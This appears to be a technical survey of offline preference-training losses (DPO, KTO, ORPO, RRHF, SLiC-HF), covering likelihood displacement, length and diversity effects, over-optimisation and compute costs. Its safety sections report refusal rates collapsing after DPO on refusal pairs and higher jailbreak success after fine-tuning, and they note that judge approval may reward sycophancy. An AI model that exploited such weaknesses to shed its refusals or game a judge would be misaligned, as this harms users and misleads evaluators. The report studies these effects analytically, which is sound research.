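Longer delays between rounds of sampling can harm training. In a mathematics test in *Humanline*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO learned significantly worse when it sampled 64 times less often on the same amount of data. Syncing and clipping removed the difference, and both the modified run and the fully online one reached 59.3% on MATH500. The reference model had to be updated less often here, every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

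Other methods combine offline and online training. Oh and colleagues describe A\*-PO, which uses stored samples to estimate how much reward each prompt can yield, then trains briefly on fresh ones. They also cite work from 2026 that reduces sampling by reusing responses from earlier versions of the policy or from other models.

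## What side effects do these objectives have on length, diversity and safety?

Preference training can make good answers less likely, make a model's answers longer and more alike, and weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Most measurements of these effects come from studies of DPO. A few studies include KTO or ORPO, and very few include RRHF or SLiC-HF in its original form.

### Good responses can become less likely

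A loss that depends only on the difference in log-probability between two responses can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Suppose a model answers a question with one word. In the training data, "No" is the chosen response, "Never" is the rejected one, and "Yes" does not appear. The table shows two possible results of training. β is 0.1, and KTO's reference point stays at zero. The SFT terms use "No" as their target, and λ is 1 for SLiC-HF and 0.1 for ORPO.

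| | Before training | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of "Never" | 40% | 7% | 2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| KTO loss, both responses added | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| SLiC-HF loss | 1.916 | 0.357 | 1.609 |
| RRHF loss | 0.916 | 0.357 | 1.609 |
| ORPO loss | 0.986 | 0.360 | 1.617 |

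"No" is ten times as likely as "Never" in both results, so DPO's loss is the same for both, even though the second model usually says "Yes". *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm makes training focus more on lowering the probability of the rejected response. Here the log-probability of "No" can rise by at most 0.92 nats, which would bring its probability to 100%, while the log-probability of "Never" can fall without limit.

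Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to other spellings of "yes".

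The explanation relies on the vector that a model stores for each token. DPO moves the model's internal state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the shared part of their vectors cancels out, and the remaining difference can point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of the chosen and rejected responses by summing the model's internal states over each one. Their score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. It has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with internal states in place of gradients. On UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, while the number of edits separating two responses predicted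 little of this fall.

In the most worrying result, training meant only to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Using the model's own samples did not prevent the problem and may have made it worse, since two samples from one model are often alike.

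A fall in the chosen responses' probability isn't always a bad sign. If SFT has already fitted the reference model to those responses, almost any change to the model will make them less likely on average. In TL;DR experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that win rates rose at first as the chosen summaries became less likely, and declined only later.

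### How well the four methods guard against this

An SFT term on the chosen response penalizes the bad result in the table. RRHF's and ORPO's losses rise in that case. SLiC-HF's loss still falls, because the hinge term decreases by more than the SFT term increases, but it falls much further in the good result. The SFT term penalizes the bad result less directly if SLiC-HF's target text is a human-written reference instead of the chosen response.

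When Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO, the refusal rate no longer dropped. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did. For ORPO, the protection from the SFT term depends on λ. In the original experiments, chosen responses still became less likely when λ was 1.0.

The SFT term can also raise the probability of the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues consider this especially serious in safety training, where the rejected response may be harmful.

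KTO's separate treatment of good and bad examples protects less than one might expect. Its sigmoid is almost a straight line near the reference point, so a loss on the good response and a gain on the bad one nearly cancel. The table shows the same total for both results. If both halves of a split pair are in the same batch, KTO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's.

The protection appears later, after the rewards have dropped. At the earlier example's rewards of −4 and −14, KTO pushes the good response up about 1.5 times as hard as it pushes the bad one down. With the gradients used to illustrate entanglement, that is just enough to stop the good response's probability from falling further. But if that probability falls very far, KTO almost stops acting on the response. Razin and colleagues left tests of KTO and ORPO to future work.

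Researchers are still working on this problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven studies that observed it in DPO. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) proposes a loss with an SFT term on the chosen response, a hinge that weakens near the margin, and a penalty that stops tokens in rejected responses from becoming extremely unlikely. The first two parts closely resemble the SLiC-HF loss.

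On Gemma3-4B, removing the SFT term lowered SLIME's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, about the same as DPO's 5.15. Removing the penalty on unlikely tokens lowered it to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov infer from benchmark scores that other methods "unlearn" good responses, but benchmark scores are weaker evidence of this than measured probabilities. They compared SLIME only with DPO and SimPO, at fixed settings.

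The benefit seems to conflict with the finding that SFT terms hold back models that have already had SFT. The relative weights of the terms may explain the conflict. SLIME gives its SFT term a tenth of the weight of its preference term, while ORPO with a λ of 0.1 gives its preference term a tenth of the weight of its SFT term.

### Length

DPO, KTO and SLiC-HF sum log-probabilities over tokens, so the same small change per token moves a long response's score more than a short one's. When people usually prefer the longer answer, a model can widen many score gaps between preferred and rejected answers at once by favouring features that long answers share. RRHF and ORPO avoid this by averaging over tokens.

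Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well length alone predicts a model's implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, than for larger ones. It was also a better predictor when a tight limit kept the policy near the reference model. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first. Penalizing length improved length-corrected win rates, but quality still declined with further training.

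*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the original LLaMA-7B, with a larger Llama model as the judge. DPO and KTO often gave less concise answers than SFT, PPO tended to give more concise ones, and ORPO stayed closest to SFT. Either ORPO's per-token averaging or its SFT term could explain its result equally well.

DPO and KTO do not always make outputs longer. Models trained with either method did well on conciseness when summarising Reddit posts, a task that made up under 1% of the training prompts. In the original experiments, KTO without SFT also kept answers at a steady length, while DPO without SFT produced rambling ones. But SLiC-HF-direct's summaries kept getting longer, so the effect on length depends on the data and the starting model as well as on the score.

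If an AI model labels the training pairs and a similar one judges the results, their bias toward long answers can lead the trained model to write longer answers and then raise its scores for doing so.

### Over-optimisation

Too much training can make answers worse while the loss keeps falling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, their name for a hinge loss with a reference model. They used seven values of β for each.

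Under all three losses, GPT-4's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Most runs with a weak limit on this drift peaked within the first quarter of the data. DPO and the hinge loss behaved alike, while IPO drifted less and the largest model trained with it hardly declined. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

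R measures quality, and the constants a and b depend on the set-up. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 2.5 times b, for example, it peaks at a d of about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

Offline losses have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but their implicit reward can be just as inaccurate for responses outside the data. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise attributes over-optimization to a constraint that acts only on responses in the dataset.

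Neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted the win rate within a given model size. Developers therefore need to check answers from several stages of training to decide when to stop.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the rise and fall as common to all variants of direct alignment methods. That claim rests on 2024 curves that do not cover KTO, ORPO or RRHF. The curves do cover a hinge loss, but without SLiC-HF's SFT term. RRHF's known failure occurred in online training, when the model exploited a separate reward model by producing empty thanks.

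### Diversity and unfamiliar domains

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the fullest test of KTO and ORPO outside their training domain. The study trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one domain and tested them on another. The three shifts were from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence.

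The figures below are for Llama models trained only on Reddit data. Each is the percentage of summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human-written reference.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| KTO without SFT | 79.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
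| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that offline methods specialise too much in their training domain. But a method can also have a large gap because it does very well in that domain. On news, DPO came within 2 points of both online methods, and PPO's gap was negative partly because training made its Reddit summaries worse than SFT's. KTO and ORPO look weaker on both the gap and the news score, since KTO trailed the online methods on news by about 8 points and ORPO by about 23.

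Switching from engineering to cooking questions made little difference, with most gaps under 8 points. This was partly because the judge accepted cooking advice written like an engineering answer. A judge told to penalise this lowered the scores of SFT and DPO models trained only on engineering questions by 3 to 4 points.

Training data from the new domain mattered more than the objective. Karouzos and colleagues used news summaries written by a larger model as the chosen responses and the original reference summaries as the rejected ones. After training on this data, SFT, KTO and ORPO each won 82% to 83% of the news comparisons, and DPO won 78.5%. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well.

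The summaries also became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means identical. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46, ORPO 0.32 and DPO 0.24. With the larger model's data, the offline methods fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the summaries followed one template, which opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human references. The template did not hurt the win rates, because the judge saw only one fluent summary at a time.

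Janiak and colleagues also found that DPO, KTO and PPO made answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning than SFT did, while ORPO did not. The methods barely differed in their combined diversity scores, which included wording and logical overlap.

### Safety

Most win rates measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers, not whether those answers are safe or true. There are few direct safety tests of KTO and ORPO, and their results conflict.

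Janiak and colleagues trained models on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety comparisons, then measured how often, as a percentage, each model gave harmful information when it should have refused. Lower figures are better. The first column uses prompts like those in training, and the other two use unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
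| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

All four preference methods refused at most about 5% of harmless prompts, so DPO and PPO did not get their low figures by refusing everything. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term explains its weak result, which fits the concern that such a term can keep rejected responses likely. The settings may have hurt KTO's result. It had the same learning rate as DPO, although it usually needs a higher one, and its β of 0.5, compared with DPO's 0.1, kept it closer to the starting model, which answered most unfamiliar harmful prompts.

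Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo on cybercrime prompts and measured the share of its answers to prompts about violence that passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Without SFT, 76.5% passed after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. When SFT came before KTO, only 61.6% passed, so KTO's result depends heavily on the training recipe.

SFT alone on safe answers from a larger model brought OLMo to 95.6% on the same test. Adding DPO cut this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. Likelihood displacement, which lowered refusal rates in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, could have caused the drop.

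Fine-tuning a safe model on an unrelated task can also make it less safe. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned chat models on subjects such as arithmetic and law, then tested them with five known attacks meant to get past their refusals. Averaged over all training lengths on GSM8K, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after SFT and 9.1% after DPO, with margins of error of about 1 percentage point. On the other three datasets, the differences among these methods were within the margins of error.

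With longer training, SFT and DPO also made models agree more with statements that express manipulative, narcissistic or callous traits, while ORPO produced no significant change. ORPO may have been safer partly because it changed the model less, since its accuracy on GSM8K after the longest training was 60.0%, against 73.5% for a variant of SFT that was almost as safe. This could also explain why the study's results differ from Janiak and colleagues', since changing a model less helps when it starts out safe but hurts when it still has to learn safety.

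The comparison has two further weaknesses. The formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues give for ORPO uses the difference in log-probabilities instead of the log odds ratio. They also included unsafe answers among the rejected responses for DPO and ORPO, which gave both methods a training signal about safety that SFT lacked.

The measured effects on truthfulness are small. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), Mistral 7B scored 66.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, before safety training and 65.2% to 65.6% after safety training with DPO or ORPO. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained three reasoning models on factual questions. KTO's TruthfulQA score was 0.1 points higher than SFT's for Qwen3-8B, 1.8 lower for Qwen3-4B and 1.7 higher for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The paper did not compare KTO with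 DPO or PPO. Neither study measured sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, which a judge's approval could easily reward.

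## What data, memory and tuning does each method need?

The reasons for replacing PPO were largely practical. KTO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF need less memory and tuning than PPO, but some of the work moves to stages before training. Newer software has also narrowed the differences between these methods and DPO.

### Where the feedback comes from

KTO needs single responses labelled good or bad. These labels can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or from automatic checks, such as running a program. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this feedback is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. But it is less consistent, because people have different standards for calling an answer good.

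ORPO and SLiC-HF-direct need pairs of responses, which usually come from side-by-side ratings. The same person judges both responses, so that person's strictness matters less. Zhao and colleagues describe comparing two summaries as more reliable than rating each one alone.

The reward or ranking model behind RRHF and SLiC-HF-sample-rank is normally trained on human comparisons, so these methods also need preference pairs, but at an earlier stage.

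### What conversion loses

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to one prompt scores of 9, 8, 4 and 3. Ranking them produces six pairs, but the preference for 9 over 8 then counts as much as the preference for 9 over 3. Keeping only the best and worst responses leaves one pair and discards the middle two responses.

Suppose four responses score 9, 8, 4 and 3. Labelling those above 6 as good preserves four of the six pairwise comparisons and loses 9 against 8 and 4 against 3. But labels can show how good the responses are overall, which comparisons can't.

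Pairs are easy to convert into labels, and Hugging Face's KTO trainer does it automatically by marking each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. SLiC-HF gives a rough measure of the accuracy lost in conversion. Its reward model, trained on pairs split this way, was about 2 percentage points less accurate than its ranking model, which was trained on intact pairs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to noise added by the conversion, but part of it may arise because the ranking model also reads both summaries together.

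Converting labels into pairs is harder because each pair needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and a chatbot user normally sees only one response. A developer could train a reward model on the labels and use it to rank new samples, but this requires the extra model that KTO avoids.

KTO also tolerates very uneven numbers of good and bad labels. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on only good or only bad examples, and recommends a conservative learning rate when all the examples are bad.

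### Models and forward passes

The table shows how many models are in memory while the policy trains and how many forward passes each example needs. A forward pass runs a model over a text to compute the probabilities it assigns to that text.

| Method | Models in memory | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value, reward, reference | at least 4 per response, plus sampling |
| DPO | policy, reference | 4 per pair |
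| KTO | policy, reference | 4 per response |
| ORPO | policy | 2 per pair |
| SLiC-HF | policy | 2 per pair, or 3 with a separate SFT target |
| RRHF | policy | 1 per response |

KTO runs both the model being trained and the reference model on each response, then again on the mismatched answer used to set the reference point. A preference pair split into two examples therefore takes eight forward passes, twice as many as in DPO. Fixing the reference point at zero reduces this to four.

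Hong and colleagues emphasise that ORPO halves DPO's forward passes, but it reduces total computation by only about a quarter. Training also requires a backward pass through the policy to compute gradients, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If one forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, a preference pair takes 6 units with ORPO and 8 with DPO.

Skipping the SFT stage doesn't necessarily reduce compute either. One pass of SFT on the chosen responses followed by one pass of DPO takes 11 units of compute per pair, while two passes of ORPO, the number Gorbatovski and colleagues used, take 12.

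### How much memory does a reference model take?

In a common set-up, each parameter of a model in training takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's running averages and a high-precision copy of the weight. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter policy takes 128 GB, and a frozen reference model of the same size adds 16 GB. Dropping the reference model saves 11% of the total, or less once the memory for intermediate results is included.

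Two techniques shrink this saving further. One is to compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and store them, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. This also saves computation when training makes several passes through the data. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the option doesn't work with streamed datasets or with a reference model that changes during training, so it can't be combined with the syncing used in *Humanline*.

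The other technique, LoRA, avoids the need for a second copy because switching off its added weights restores the reference model. The reference passes still take time. LoRA seems to reduce KTO's quality only slightly, if at all. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with SFT and then KTO, the model trained with LoRA scored 59.97 on GSM8K, against 60.20 with full training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly higher, at 11.14% against 10.59%.

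KTO can also run without a reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that this variant uses less memory than any existing method, because a batch of single responses is half the size of a batch of pairs. But the variant did worse than standard KTO on most benchmarks and was harder to tune. Changing the weight on good examples from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points.

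### The cost of sampling and judging

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF's resource requirements with those of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO summariser. Here p is the number of parameters in the policy.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF-sample-rank | SLiC-HF-direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Responses sampled | 1 million | 800,000 | none |
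| Responses that can be sampled in parallel | one batch | whole training set | – |

The fourfold difference in memory applies only to the weights. If each trained parameter takes 16 bytes and each frozen one takes 2, PPO's four equally large models (two trained, two frozen) need 36 bytes per policy parameter, a little over twice the 16 that SLiC-HF needs.

SLiC-HF and PPO use a similar number of samples. The table lists 800,000 for SLiC-HF, but eight samples for each of the 123,169 posts would be about 985,000, so the two totals may be even closer. SLiC-HF saves more in waiting time than in samples. PPO updated the policy after each batch of 512 samples, so a million samples took nearly 2,000 consecutive rounds. SLiC-HF's samples all come from the same frozen model, so enough machines could generate them all at once. The model can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight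 summaries.

The table leaves out the resources needed for SLiC-HF's ranking model, which was about 14 times as large as the main policy and made seven comparisons per post. Smaller T5 ranking models did not train reliably. The ranking model was therefore the largest model trained in these experiments, although it never had to be in memory at the same time as the policy.

RRHF also moves some computation out of training and into sampling and scoring responses beforehand. Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in 4 to 6 hours on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, and sampling took another 4 to 6 hours on the same hardware. The online version took about 30 hours. Offline RRHF was therefore 2.5 to 4 times faster with sampling included, compared with five to seven times faster for training alone. Including the reward model's scoring time would reduce the ratio a little more.

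### Settings and learning rates

Each of the four losses has few settings of its own. The learning rates below come from different models, so they don't show which method needs the highest rate.

| Method | Settings in the loss | Published starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KTO | β, weights on good and bad examples | 0.1, 1 and 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ORPO | λ | 0.1 to 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
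| SLiC-HF | margin δ, SFT weight λ | δ = 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| RRHF | none | – | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Hong and colleagues set ORPO's λ to 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, although they write that ORPO has no special hyperparameters and that they set only the learning rate and the number of passes. RRHF's loss has no settings only because Yuan and colleagues removed the margin and gave both terms equal weight. RRHF and SLiC-HF-sample-rank also require sampling choices, such as the number of candidates and the temperature, which controls how varied the candidates are.

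For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate matters more than any other setting. The best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. They attribute this to KTO subtracting the reference point, which makes its rewards smaller. They recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimiser. If the rewards of good and bad examples both fall during training, the rate is probably too high.

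*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests a β below 0.1 when the model has had SFT on the same data, and between 0.1 and 0.5 when the starting model is already strong. The best values in the paper were 0.25 for Llama-3 8B Instruct and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. KTO needs at least two examples in memory at once to form a mismatched pair. The paper recommends total batch sizes of 8 to 128, and Hugging Face advises processing at least four examples per step.

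Training libraries don't always follow this advice. Hugging Face's KTO trainer defaults to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and its documentation advises against going higher for most models when β is 0.1. Ludwig's example configurations use 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both DPO and KTO. These values are a fifth and a tenth, respectively, of the rate recommended in the KTO paper.

The choice of learning rate can also bias research comparing these methods. Suppose two methods are equally good at their best settings, but one works best at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the other at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The first will look better if a study uses the lower rate for both, and the second will look better if it uses the higher rate. Comparing methods at a single rate therefore tests which one suits that rate, even though only the loss differs between runs.

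The learning rates used in the original KTO and ORPO papers make their comparisons with DPO less fair. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO at DPO's default learning rate, and Hong and colleagues ran DPO at ten times that default. Gorbatovski and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues made fairer comparisons by tuning each method separately.

### Which methods do libraries still support?

Hugging Face's TRL is the main library for these methods, with 3 million downloads a month in early 2026. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced the first version with a stable interface. DPO was in the stable part, and ORPO was in the experimental part, where code may change without the same guarantees. KTO was among the next candidates for promotion to the stable part. It has since moved to the main package, while Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still lists ORPO's trainer as experimental.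 Promotion depends on how much people use a method relative to the work of maintaining it, so KTO's move is a modest sign of demand.

SLiC is available in TRL as the DPO trainer's hinge option. The default β of 0.1 gives it a margin of 10 nats, ten times the one in SLiC-HF. The trainer can combine several losses, so users can add an SFT term. It has no RRHF option, but adding RRHF to an SFT script should not be difficult, since Yuan and colleagues needed only about 30 extra lines of code.

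The TRL announcement compares nine training libraries. Five offer DPO, but only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offer KTO and ORPO, and LLaMA-Factory relies on TRL's code for both. Eight of the nine support some form of reinforcement learning.

The models released with the original work were mostly demonstrations. Hong and colleagues published two versions of Mistral 7B trained with ORPO, and Yuan and colleagues published Wombat. Hugging Face's KTO example trains a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model in about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Commercial use is hard to measure because, as Hugging Face notes, most deployments are private. Research from 2025 and 2026 has used KTO to learn from code tests and phone users' clicks, and ORPO to distil reasoning and edit facts.

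### When each method is a reasonable choice

KTO is the natural choice when feedback consists of separate good and bad ratings, especially if one kind is much more common. For preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO if the data is clean and consistent, and KTO if it is noisy or contradictory. Independent comparisons have not found a clear advantage for KTO on pairs, so DPO is the safer starting point unless there is good reason to think many labels are wrong.

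ORPO makes sense for training a base model on preference pairs in a single run, when simplicity matters more than a small gain in quality. Saving memory is a weaker reason to choose it, because DPO can also avoid holding a second copy of the model by using stored log-probabilities or LoRA. If there is time for a short SFT stage, following it with ORPO's preference term alone is likely to give a better chat model.

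Zhao and colleagues recommend SLiC-HF-direct for quick experiments on existing comparisons, but summary length needs monitoring because it can keep growing. The sample-rank version suits a team that already has a good pairwise judge and can generate many responses in parallel. The same ranked pairs would work with DPO, which did better than the original SLiC-HF loss in most later tests.

RRHF is worth considering when each prompt already has several responses from different sources and a reliable ranking. If there are only two responses per prompt, or the judge ranking them is weak, there is little reason to choose RRHF over DPO.
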